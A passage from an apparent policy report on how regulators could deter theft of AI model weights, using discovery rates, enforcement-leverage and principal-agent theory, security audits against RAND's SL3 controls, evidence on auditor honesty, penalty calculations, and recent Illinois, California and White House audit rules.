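
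On average, 995.25 of the 1,000 labs would have a clean year, meaning one without a discovered theft, and 297 of those labs would be weak. A clean year therefore lowers the regulator's suspicion that a lab is weak only from 30 per cent to 29.8 per cent. After ten clean years in a row, the suspicion would still be 28.4 per cent, and halving it would take about 118 clean years. If every theft were discovered, about five clean years would be enough.

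A lower discovery rate doesn't change how strongly a discovered theft points to weak security, because it reduces discoveries at weak and strong labs in the same proportion and leaves the ratio at four to one. If strong labs are better at noticing thefts, the ratio is lower. But a year with no discovered theft loses almost all its value as evidence, since a weak lab has a 99 per cent chance of such a year and a strong lab a 99.75 per cent chance. Even five such years would give a regulator almost no reason to move a lab down the pyramid.

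### Tit-for-tat with poor information

Tit-for-tat depends on the regulator noticing when a firm cheats. Under the textbook payoffs used earlier, a firm gains 2 points by cheating for one round and loses 3 in the next if the regulator has noticed. The regulator must therefore notice more than two times in three to make cheating a net loss for the firm. A regulator that could learn of poor security only through discovered thefts would have a 1 per cent chance of noticing it each year.

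Rare discovery also makes it hard for a regulator to decide when to forgive a lab. Suppose the regulator learns of a theft, gets tougher on the lab and waits for it to improve. The regulator will almost certainly learn of no thefts in the next year, whether or not the lab changes anything. The record of thefts therefore won't help it tell whether it is still punishing a lab that has reformed or forgiving one that has done nothing.

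It will also sometimes punish a lab that never cheated, since strong labs suffer thefts as well. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this difficulty in a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each member could profit by secretly selling more, and none can see what the others produce. They can all see the market price, but it falls both when a member cheats and when demand drops.

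The members respond by agreeing on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return for a fixed period to the output they would have chosen without a cartel, and everyone's profits fall. Then they restrict output again. Green and Porter show that this can hold the cartel together if the added risk of setting off a low-profit period offsets each member's profit from selling a little more.

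If the scheme works, no member ever cheats, but periods of punishment still occur whenever demand is weak enough. The members know that weak demand is to blame, yet they have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would be safe if they ignored a low price whenever they felt sure that nobody had cheated. In earlier models of cartels, members could infer from the price whether anyone had cheated, and the threat of punishment was so effective that it was never carried out. Green and Porter attribute that result to the assumption of certainty.

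The enforcement pyramid rests on a similar hope, that a regulator with a severe sanction will seldom have to use it. A regulator with poor information would have to use it from time to time, and the better its threats worked, the more often the lab it punished would be innocent. Suppose the $40 billion fine persuaded every lab to adopt the safeguards. Each lab would still have a 5 per cent chance of theft a year, and somebody would still discover one theft in twenty. Every lab that paid the fine would then be one that had adopted the safeguards. The regulator would know this but would still have to collect the fine to keep its threat credible.

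A cartel can do this because it needs nobody's permission to lower its own profits. A regulator has to justify a penalty to a court, which would be hard if it knew the lab had complied. Braithwaite's managers, who resented punishment when they thought they had behaved responsibly, would have good reason to resent such a penalty. The cartel's members also all see a new price in every period, and cheating soon affects that price. At the discovery rate in the example, the regulator of a single weak lab would wait about a century for the first discovered theft.

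A regulator might still borrow the cartel's fixed punishment period, which ends without anyone having to prove that conduct has improved. It could put a lab under tougher supervision for three years after a discovered theft, whoever was at fault. This would settle when to forgive the lab, but the supervision would have to be very unpleasant to replace a $40 billion fine.

### Closer inspection after a first offence

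Some regulators appear to secure compliance with small fines and few inspections. According to the abstract of *Regulatory dealing*, a paper on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency rarely pursues the violators it finds, and the expected penalty for those it does pursue is small compared with the cost of complying. Firms still comply a good deal of the time. If regulators of AI labs could do the same, they would not need a $30 billion fine.

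*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington 1988) proposed the best-known explanation. As Cason and Gangadharan describe Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the good group and fines violators there lightly, while firms in the bad group face more inspections and larger fines. A firm in the good group moves to the bad group when an inspector finds a violation, and has a chance of moving back when a later inspection finds it complying. Much of the punishment for a violation is the time the firm then spends in the bad group, so the regulator gets more deterrence from each small fine, an effect economists call enforcement leverage.

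Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory with 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, each playing a firm that could comply or violate. Players in the good group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 experimental dollars for violating. In the bad group, the chance was 50 per cent and the fine was 300. In one version, complying cost 200 a round, and players in the bad group had a 90 per cent chance of returning to the good group if an inspector found them complying.

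A player's best plan was to comply in the bad group and violate in the good one. In any single round in the bad group, violating was the better choice, because it cost an average of 150 and complying cost 200. But a player who complied would leave the bad group after about two rounds on average. He could then violate in the good group at an average cost of 10 a round until an inspector caught him, which would take about five rounds. Over the whole cycle he would pay about 68 a round, less than half the cost of staying in the bad group and violating.

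In this version the students did roughly that, complying 63 per cent of the time in the bad group and 11 per cent in the good one. Compliance responded to costs less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by supposing that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. Evidence from real industries also gives the idea some support. Studies they cite found that American pulp and paper mills were inspected more often for three to six months after a violation, and that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

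Stronger evidence comes from American air pollution rules, under which the EPA puts the worst repeat offenders in a special category of high-priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used a model of plants and regulators to estimate that ending this escalation would raise pollution damage by 164 per cent if fines stayed the same, and that the regulator would have to raise fines by 519 per cent to hold pollution steady. These are simulations, but they suggest that treating repeat offenders more severely can be very effective when the regulator can see the offences. Blundell and colleagues illustrate their model with a simple case in which the regulator inspects every plant in every period and each inspection reveals any violation.

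When the theft of weights is rarely discovered, it is hard to move a firm into the bad group in the first place. Harrington's scheme does nothing to a firm until it is caught, and a firm with middling compliance costs will cheat until then. With the 20 per cent chance of inspection used in the laboratory experiment, a player following the best plan would comply in about 31 per cent of rounds. If a regulator moved firms into the bad group only after a discovered theft, and so had a 1 per cent chance a year of catching an AI firm with weak security, that firm would cheat for an average of 100 years before its first spell of closer inspection, and would comply about 2 per cent of the time.

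Even 31 per cent compliance would be a poor result for a lab, because a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once and can choose a time when the lab's security is poor. Partial compliance does more good at a factory, which emits less smoke if it complies a third of the time than if it never complies.

Other versions of the scheme have a similar problem. Cason and Gangadharan describe Greenberg's proposal to add a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can ever leave. In theory the third group greatly reduces violations, because firms will do almost anything to stay out of it. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up there. A regulator that counted each discovered theft as a violation would make this mistake whenever it discovered that a state had stolen from a well-secured, compliant lab.

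An earlier tax experiment, which Cason and Gangadharan also describe, suggests that a regulator can make more use of a rare detection by investigating past conduct. People complied more when being caught led to audits of their earlier years than when it led to audits of later years, because they couldn't escape by behaving well afterwards. Cason and Gangadharan doubt that this would work for pollution, since nobody can go back and measure last year's emissions. AI labs may fall between these two cases, because an investigator could read old access logs, but only if the lab had kept them.

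Raymond (1999), in a reply to Harrington also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold when the regulator doesn't know those costs. An AI regulator would have only a rough idea of them, and the lab would be its main source of information. *Regulatory dealing* instead explains the EPA's apparent leniency as a bargain in which the agency overlooks violations in some places to win more compliance in others, which is possible only if the agency knows about the violations.

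### Using evidence of effort

In all these schemes, a regulator could escalate sooner if it had evidence other than discovered thefts. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a general form of this problem, in which one party wants another to make an effort but cannot observe it. He showed that it helps to base someone's pay on a signal besides the result of their work if that signal provides information about effort that the result does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

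One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman who looks after a machine. The more care he takes, the longer the machine is likely to run, but it can also fail because of a part he can't control. If the owner sees only how long the machine lasted, she has to pay him less for an early breakdown even when it was bad luck. If she can find out which part failed, she can pay him more when the fault was outside his control. He then bears less risk and has the same reason to be careful, so both can be better off.

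To state the principle exactly, let *a* be the agent's effort, *x* the result and *y* the extra signal. For each level of effort, f(x, y; a) gives the probability of seeing a particular result and signal together. The signal is uninformative if this probability can split into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the second factor, which does not contain *y*, so anyone who already knows the result learns nothing about effort from the signal. Holmstrom proved, under some technical assumptions, that a signal can improve the contract if and only if the probability does not split in this way. His proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers small changes in effort, but a lab may face a cruder choice between good and poor security. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) gives a condition that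 also covers larger changes.

For a lab, effort is the care it takes over security, and the result is whether anyone discovers a theft that year. An inspector's finding that forty engineers can copy the weights is informative about effort because it is more likely at a lab with weak security than at one with strong security, even when no one has discovered a theft at either. The length of a lab's written security policy would be uninformative if weak and strong labs all hired the same consultants to write it.

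The worked example has already used the principle once. The fine had to be $40 billion when the regulator knew only that a theft had occurred, but $30 billion was enough when it could also find out whether the lab had the safeguards. That extra information saved strong labs an average of $100 million a year. But the regulator could use it only after a theft was discovered, so it didn't shorten the 100-year wait.

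Even poor evidence is much more useful if the regulator can collect it in clean years. To use invented numbers again, a weak lab might fail a rather bad check 60 per cent of the time and a strong lab 30 per cent of the time. A failure would raise the regulator's 30 per cent suspicion to about 46 per cent, and a pass would lower it to about 20 per cent. The regulator would learn as much from one pass as from 74 clean years. Because the check would wrongly fault nearly a third of strong labs, no lab should lose its licence over a failure, but the regulator could reasonably use the results to decide where to send an inspector next.

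Holmstrom found that an informative signal has some value however noisy it is, provided that collecting and using it costs nothing. A principal can make pay depend a little on weak signals and more on strong ones. By the same reasoning, a regulator could respond to a weak sign of poor security with a phone call and save penalties for stronger evidence.

Part of Holmstrom's analysis reaches a conclusion similar to Becker's. If a check reveals effort precisely and the penalty can be very large, even a tiny chance of a check is enough to make the agent work. A regulator could then inspect labs very rarely and almost at random, but it would need a huge fine and would face the problems of collecting it.

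Limits on penalties also affect which evidence is worth having. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that an informative signal can be worthless when the agent has nothing more to lose. If a disaster at a firm already means its manager will get nothing, there is no point in paying to find out whether he was lazy, because his pay cannot fall below zero. Similarly, if a discovered theft already takes everything a lab has, proof of poor security cannot increase the penalty. Evidence about its security might still matter for fairness, since a lab with strong security would want the chance to clear itself. In a year with no discovered theft, the lab still has its licence and profits, and the regulator can take some of them away. On this argument, substitute evidence is most useful for deterrence in those years.

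Holmstrom says that his principle does not show how valuable a signal is. A check costs money, and one that is barely informative may not be worth paying for. The agent in his model also chooses only how hard to work, while a lab can choose what to work on. If the lab knows that inspectors will count the engineers who can copy the weights, it can reduce that number and neglect something they do not count. The check will then reveal less about the lab's security than it did before anyone relied on it.

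## Can audits of a lab's safeguards stand in for observed breaches?

A regulator could penalise AI labs for lacking required safeguards, which inspectors can check, instead of waiting for evidence of a theft that may never be discovered. Police likewise fine drivers for speeding without waiting for them to crash. Other industries are already regulated this way, and RAND has studied how the security regimes for nuclear, chemical and health care firms get them to adopt standards.

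Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for the harm they cause with requiring them to take precautions in advance. Liability works badly when the person responsible can't pay in full or is likely to escape a claim because nobody traces the harm to him. Both problems arise with stolen weights, which is an economic reason to audit safeguards rather than wait for breaches. But Shavell also pointed out that a firm often knows more about its own risks than a regulator does, so a rule written in advance may require the wrong precautions. Inspecting everyone also costs more than pursuing only those who do harm, although with so few labs this cost should be small.

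An audit can stand in for an observed breach only if the safeguards it checks make theft less likely and the auditor reports what she finds. Some evidence exists on both points, most of it from outside AI.

### What an auditor would check

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) gives a detailed list of 262 controls (individual safeguards or procedures), which RAND adapted from a general catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a lab could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months.

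NIST's catalogue covers topics such as who may hold an administrator's account and how a company keeps logs, vets staff and buys equipment. NIST's guide for assessors tells them to examine documents, interview people and test systems. To check the earlier example rule, that staff may reach the weights only through an interface that does not let them copy the file, an auditor would read the lab's list of people with direct access, ask some engineers how they load a model, and then try to copy the file from an ordinary engineer's account. The list might name twelve people while the system lets forty copy the file, and only the test would show this.

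Testing takes time, so an auditor would probably test only a sample of controls, and sampling produces errors even if she is honest and skilled. Suppose each control has a 99 per cent chance of being in place at a strong lab and a 95 per cent chance at a weak one. On average, the strong lab lacks 2.6 of the 262 controls and the weak lab lacks 13. If the auditor tests 20 controls chosen at random and faults any lab missing at least one of them, she will fault about 64 per cent of weak labs and 18 per cent of strong ones.

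Testing all 262 safeguards would help only if she also changed her standard, because 93 per cent of strong labs would have at least one gap. If she faulted only labs with seven or more gaps, she would misjudge about 2 per cent of strong labs and about 2 per cent of weak ones. In practice, gaps tend to cluster, since a lab that neglects one set of logs often neglects others. Gaps also differ in seriousness, and a single one that lets forty engineers copy the weights matters more than a dozen late training certificates.

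RAND wrote the SL3 controls to stop organised cybercrime and insiders. A lab could pass a perfect SL3 audit and still lose its weights to an intelligence service, like the compliant lab in the first section. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for SL5, the highest level. But RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that labs would need help from national security agencies to do so. A regulator that penalised every lab below SL5 would therefore penalise them all without learning which was worst.

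An SL3 audit is still somewhat relevant to theft by states, because a state will use an easy route if a lab leaves one open. A spy who takes a job at a lab first has to get past the controls meant for dishonest employees. If those controls are missing, the state doesn't need its more advanced techniques.

### Whether safeguards predict fewer breaches

Insurers have a commercial reason to find out which safeguards work. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about six times less likely to have an incident than firms that did not. Firms that required a second proof of identity at every sensitive login were only 1.4 times less likely.

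*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023), a Microsoft study, found that the same safeguard cut the risk of an attacker taking over an account by more than 99 per cent. This is compatible with the smaller second figure above, which concerns a whole firm rather than a single account. An intruder may still get into a firm through one account that was left unprotected, or through a software flaw that requires no account. A regulator of AI labs wants to know the effect on the whole firm.

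The British government reports an even larger difference than Marsh McLennan's. It says that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic areas of security, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. But organisations apply for the certificate voluntarily, and those that do probably also have better managers, newer computers and fewer staff who click on suspicious attachments. Some of the difference in claims is therefore probably due to these advantages rather than to the certificate.

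Selection can also make good security look harmful. A bank attracts more attackers than a bakery because it has more to steal, so it may suffer more breaches even though it spends more on security. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviews the research and shows how simple comparisons can lead to the false conclusion that spending on security or installing updates makes a firm more likely to be compromised. When researchers accounted for each firm's exposure and the number of threats it faced, better security did help explain which firms avoided compromise, especially when the researchers measured security in several ways.

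Even a good predictor of breaches gives weak evidence about a single firm when breaches are uncommon. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu et al., 2015) describes a method that uses 258 features measurable from outside an organisation, such as badly configured servers and malicious traffic from its network. The method flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that later had a reported incident, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. If 20 organisations in every 1,000 have an incident, it would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 others. The list would help a regulator decide where to inspect first, but it would be a poor basis for punishment because most of the organisations on it would not have had a reported incident.

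All these studies count only the incidents that somebody noticed, so they partly share the problem that audits are supposed to solve. Suppose a new logging system halves thefts and doubles the share that victims notice. Among 100 firms without it, intruders steal from 20 and five find out. Among 100 firms with it, intruders steal from ten and five find out. An insurer would see five claims from each group and might conclude that the logging system was worthless.

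Insurance claims also come mostly from crime, especially ransom attacks. A gang that wants money can give up on a well-defended firm and try another, so part of a safeguard's apparent benefit comes from diverting attacks to other firms. A state that wants one particular model's weights can't switch targets. For this reason alone, the risk reduction that insurers measure is probably larger than what a lab would get against a state.

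Investigations after a breach have a different bias, because investigators who know that a theft has happened look hard for a cause. Verizon, which investigates thefts of payment-card data, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had examined over ten years was fully compliant with the card industry's security standard when it was breached. This is weaker support for the standard than it seems, because investigators who checked a strong lab that hard against all 262 SL3 controls would nearly always find at least one gap. Target, the American retailer, passed an assessment against the card standard in September 2013. About two months later, thieves broke into its payment systems and stole some 40 million card numbers.

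The evidence supports treating missing safeguards as a sign of greater risk from criminals and careless or dishonest staff. No comparable data exist for theft by states, so a regulator would have to rely on expert judgement about how such thefts work. Letting hundreds of people download its weights is very unlikely to make a lab safer, but nobody knows how much safer the lab becomes when it stops, and the chances of theft in the worked example are still invented.

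### What a checklist leaves out

A lab's controls may predict breaches less well once penalties depend on them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers people who have several jobs to do, such as a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores. She will spend more time on what the test covers and may spend less on curiosity and clear thinking, which it doesn't cover. If the neglected work is important enough, the school may do better to pay her a flat salary.

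In their model, an agent divides his effort between task 1, which the principal can measure, and task 2, which she can't. The best reward for each measured unit of task 1 is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more work on each task. C is the agent's cost of effort, and its subscripts show how the cost of a little more work on one task changes as he does more of that task or the other. The denominator lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r). The important part for security is the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each unit of measured work he adds.

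Suppose the agent doesn't mind risk, so the denominator is 1, and that a unit of measured work is worth 10 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 8. If each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by half a unit, the best reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If it reduces unmeasured work by one and a quarter units, the best reward is zero, because the principal loses as much as she gains. If measured work makes the other task easier, and each extra unit adds a quarter of a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward rises to 12.

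A lab security engineer who spends the spring collecting screenshots for an auditor has less time to look for intruders, study how a foreign service might recruit a colleague, or fix a newly discovered flaw. Those tasks are hard to put on a checklist, and they matter most against the strongest attackers. But some tasks on the checklist also help with this other work. If a lab has to record every copy of its weights, its staff can more easily notice an extra one.

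The sensible response is to reserve heavy penalties for labs that lack any of a fairly short list of safeguards that help with other security work and are hard to fake, such as restricting direct access to the weights. An auditor can still report on the rest of the 262 safeguards, and the inspector can discuss them with the lab at the base of the enforcement pyramid.

### Whether auditors report what they find

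The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years.

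About half the plants continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers with no connection to the audit repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported at most about one violator in eight. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

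Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Once the reports were accurate, some plants apparently decided that cleaning up was cheaper than arguing with the regulator.

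The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI regulator that copied only one of them might see much less improvement. Security is also harder to re-check than chimney emissions. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the readings, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a lab restricts access "adequately". Controls with a yes-or-no test, such as whether an ordinary account can copy the model weights, would be the easiest to re-check.

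More inspections of the usual kind may achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment that the same four economists ran alongside the audit experiment. They doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff were already good at finding the most extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them. For AI labs, this suggests that the truthfulness of audits and the regulator's response to them matter more than the number of visits.

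Auditors can also become more lenient with sites they know. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories may have improved between visits. Still, a regulator would be wise to change a lab's auditor every few years, even though a new auditor needs time to learn how the lab works.

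Many American defence contractors lacked some of the required security measures when the Pentagon let them vouch for themselves instead of using an outside auditor. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to follow a NIST standard with 110 requirements, and at first a company vouched for its compliance by accepting the contract. The Pentagon's inspector general visited ten contractors for a 2019 report and found basic lapses such as weak passwords and logins without a second check. In a rule published in September 2020, the Pentagon said that only 36 per cent of the contractors its own assessors had examined on site had all 110 requirements in place. The Pentagon did not choose those contractors at random, and some of the others may have had an approved plan to meet the remaining requirements.

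The Pentagon then made contractors score themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing requirement, so the lowest possible score is minus 203. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at minus 142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. Fraud cases are extreme, and most self-scores are surely not 246 points off, but before the subpoena the Pentagon had no way to tell that this one was wrong.

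The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began to write into contracts in November 2025, bases its outside checks on how sensitive a contractor's information is. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves, many of those in the middle must hire an accredited private assessor, and government assessors examine those at the top. The contractor still chooses and pays the private assessor, as in Gujarat's old system, but government assessors must first examine the assessing firm's own security. That examination confirms that the firm can protect its computers, but not that it will report a good customer's failures.

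### How large the penalty would have to be

In the worked example, the required safeguards cost a lab $300 million a year. Suppose that each year auditors fault 60 per cent of weak labs and 20 per cent of strong ones. By adopting the safeguards, a lab cuts its chance of an adverse finding by 40 percentage points, so a penalty of $750 million per finding is enough to offset the cost. The rule is

penalty = cost of security ÷ (share of weak labs faulted − share of strong labs faulted)

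This is a fortieth of the $30 billion fine needed when the regulator could act only on discovered thefts at labs without the safeguards. The penalty also comes sooner, because a weak lab could expect its first adverse finding in under two years instead of after about a century. The executives who decided not to pay for the safeguards would therefore probably still be at the lab to answer for that decision.

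Audit errors quickly raise the penalty needed for deterrence, because passing weak labs or faulting strong ones by mistake narrows the gap between the shares of weak and strong labs that are faulted.

| Weak labs faulted | Strong labs faulted | Penalty needed per finding | Average a strong lab pays each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | $353 million | $18 million |
| 60% | 20% | $750 million | $150 million |
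| 40% | 20% | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| 60% | 40% | $1.5 billion | $600 million |
| 25% | 20% | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |

Raising either error rate by 20 percentage points doubles the penalty from $750 million to $1.5 billion. But strong labs suffer much more from false alarms. When auditors fault 40 per cent of them, each pays an average of $600 million a year in penalties, twice what it spends on safeguards. It would pay $900 million without the safeguards, but it might well still doubt that they are worthwhile, and pointing out the higher figure would not build much goodwill.

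If 30 per cent of labs are weak, as before, then even when audits lead to penalties for 60 per cent of weak labs and only 20 per cent of strong ones, 44 per cent of the penalties go to strong labs. That is a higher share than under the $40 billion fine on any discovered theft. Each penalty is far smaller, but a regulator would still struggle to defend a system in which nearly half the labs it punished had done what it asked.

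A second audit of each faulted lab would help a great deal. If an independent assessor confirmed 90 per cent of correct findings and overturned three-quarters of the false alarms, the regulator would penalise 54 per cent of weak labs and 5 per cent of strong ones. The necessary penalty would fall to about $612 million, a strong lab would pay about $31 million a year on average, and the strong labs' share of the penalties would drop to about 18 per cent. Because only faulted labs need the second audit, it costs much less than auditing everyone twice. The second assessor has to judge the lab separately, since one who only rereads the first auditor's file will repeat her mistakes.

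Auditing faulted labs a second time doesn't catch false passes, which dishonest auditors produce in large numbers. Suppose auditors suppressed four out of every five findings to keep their customers. They would report only 12 per cent of weak labs and 4 per cent of strong ones, and the necessary penalty would rise from $750 million to $3.75 billion. To catch this, someone would have to re-check some of the labs that passed, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

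The calculation also assumes that a lab must choose between real security and none. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning suggests a cheaper choice, which is to spend on passing the audit. Say a lab can spend $60 million a year on tidy documents and well-rehearsed interviews, and so cut its chance of a finding from 60 to 30 per cent without becoming any harder to rob. With a penalty of $750 million, the lab's total yearly costs would be:

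- $450 million if it did nothing, all of it in expected penalties
- $450 million if it bought real security, at $300 million for the safeguards and $150 million in expected penalties
- $285 million if it only prepared for the audit, at $60 million for the preparation and $225 million in expected penalties

The lab would prepare for the audit. For real security to be the better investment, the penalty would have to exceed $2.4 billion, more than three times the original figure. The alternative, which costs a tiny fraction of $2.4 billion, is to make the audit harder to prepare for by visiting unannounced, testing the system instead of relying on interviews, and checking a sample of controls that the lab doesn't know in advance.

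### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors now

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of AI labs' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. California followed in September with two laws on who may audit AI companies, SB 813 and AB 1405. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

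| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large | No | No, but the signatories have promised one |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The lab | The lab, if it wants an audit | The lab |
| Who pays? | The lab, but not according to the result | Mainly left to the lab, subject to conflict-of-interest rules | Not specified |
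| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody repeats the audit; the state receives a redacted report | The state registers auditors and can credential some | Not specified |
| Does it cover the theft of weights? | Yes, through the lab's own framework | Only where another law requires safeguards | Not by name |

The Illinois law comes closest to auditing weight security. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* confirms that the signed law requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, also requires developers to comply with their frameworks and auditors to report whether they have substantially done so. The law sets no minimum level of protection,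 so a lab that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 could fail its audit, while a lab with weaker security could pass because it had promised less.

The same text bars the lab and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids the lab from tying payment to the findings. These rules are useful, but the auditors in Gujarat wanted to be hired again, and most presumably didn't own shares in the plants they visited. Nothing in the Illinois audit section stops a lab from replacing an auditor it found too strict.

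The lab may also redact the report to protect its cybersecurity. It must send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who are entitled only to that version even if they ask for more. Redaction makes sense because a list of the weak points in a lab's defences would be very useful to a thief. But a lab could most easily justify redacting the pages on weight security, so the officials who decide on penalties might never read them. Letting officials read the full report in a secure room at the lab would reduce the risk of a leak without hiding the findings from them.

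The penalties are also far smaller than any figure in the calculation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If each adverse finding led to one $3 million penalty, adopting the safeguards would cost a lab $300 million and save it an average of $1.2 million a year in penalties. Any pressure on the lab would have to come from the published summary and from the lab's customers and investors.

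California regulates the auditors more closely but does not require anyone to hire them. From January 2029, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or send someone to a company where that person was responsible for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

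Weight security enters the California system through an earlier law, SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. An audit of compliance with SB 53 could therefore examine those protections. Labs have some reason to request such an audit, because it can help reduce their legal liability for harm. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing state-credentialed auditors on site at AI companies, which would make it harder for a lab to prepare for a visit.

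The Accord is mainly about what models might do to other people. Its first promise, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is to monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure that models do not hack other systems. The company's own team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports. None of these commitments mentions preventing theft of the model. A company could include weight security among its cybersecurity controls, but it could also comply fully with the Accord without letting an auditor examine how it protects its weights.

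The Accord also does not set auditor qualifications, standards of independence or audit methods, and it does not require companies to publish the results, according to National Law Review. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

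Some of the most vocal supporters of stricter rules sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord needs minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent reviews of their work. She discloses that she runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose title discloses its author's interest, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. These proposals may be right, but they would also bring audit firms customers and keep out cheaper competitors. A firm that sells audits is also less likely to propose that the state choose the auditor and set the fee.

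TechNet, a coalition of technology executives whose companies would pay for the audits, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the case that the profession the law describes does not exist. TechNet's objection is weaker than it was in May, at least on weight security, because auditors can now use RAND's SL3 controls as a standard.

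Illinois could adopt the Gujarat reforms without building a large inspectorate, because it would have perhaps half a dozen labs to cover. It could charge each large developer a fixed fee, assign it an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, and pay a separate team to re-check a few controls at every lab, including those that passed the audit. That team could also go beyond the auditor's checklist and try to steal the weights.

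## What do red-team tests show about resistance to a state attacker?

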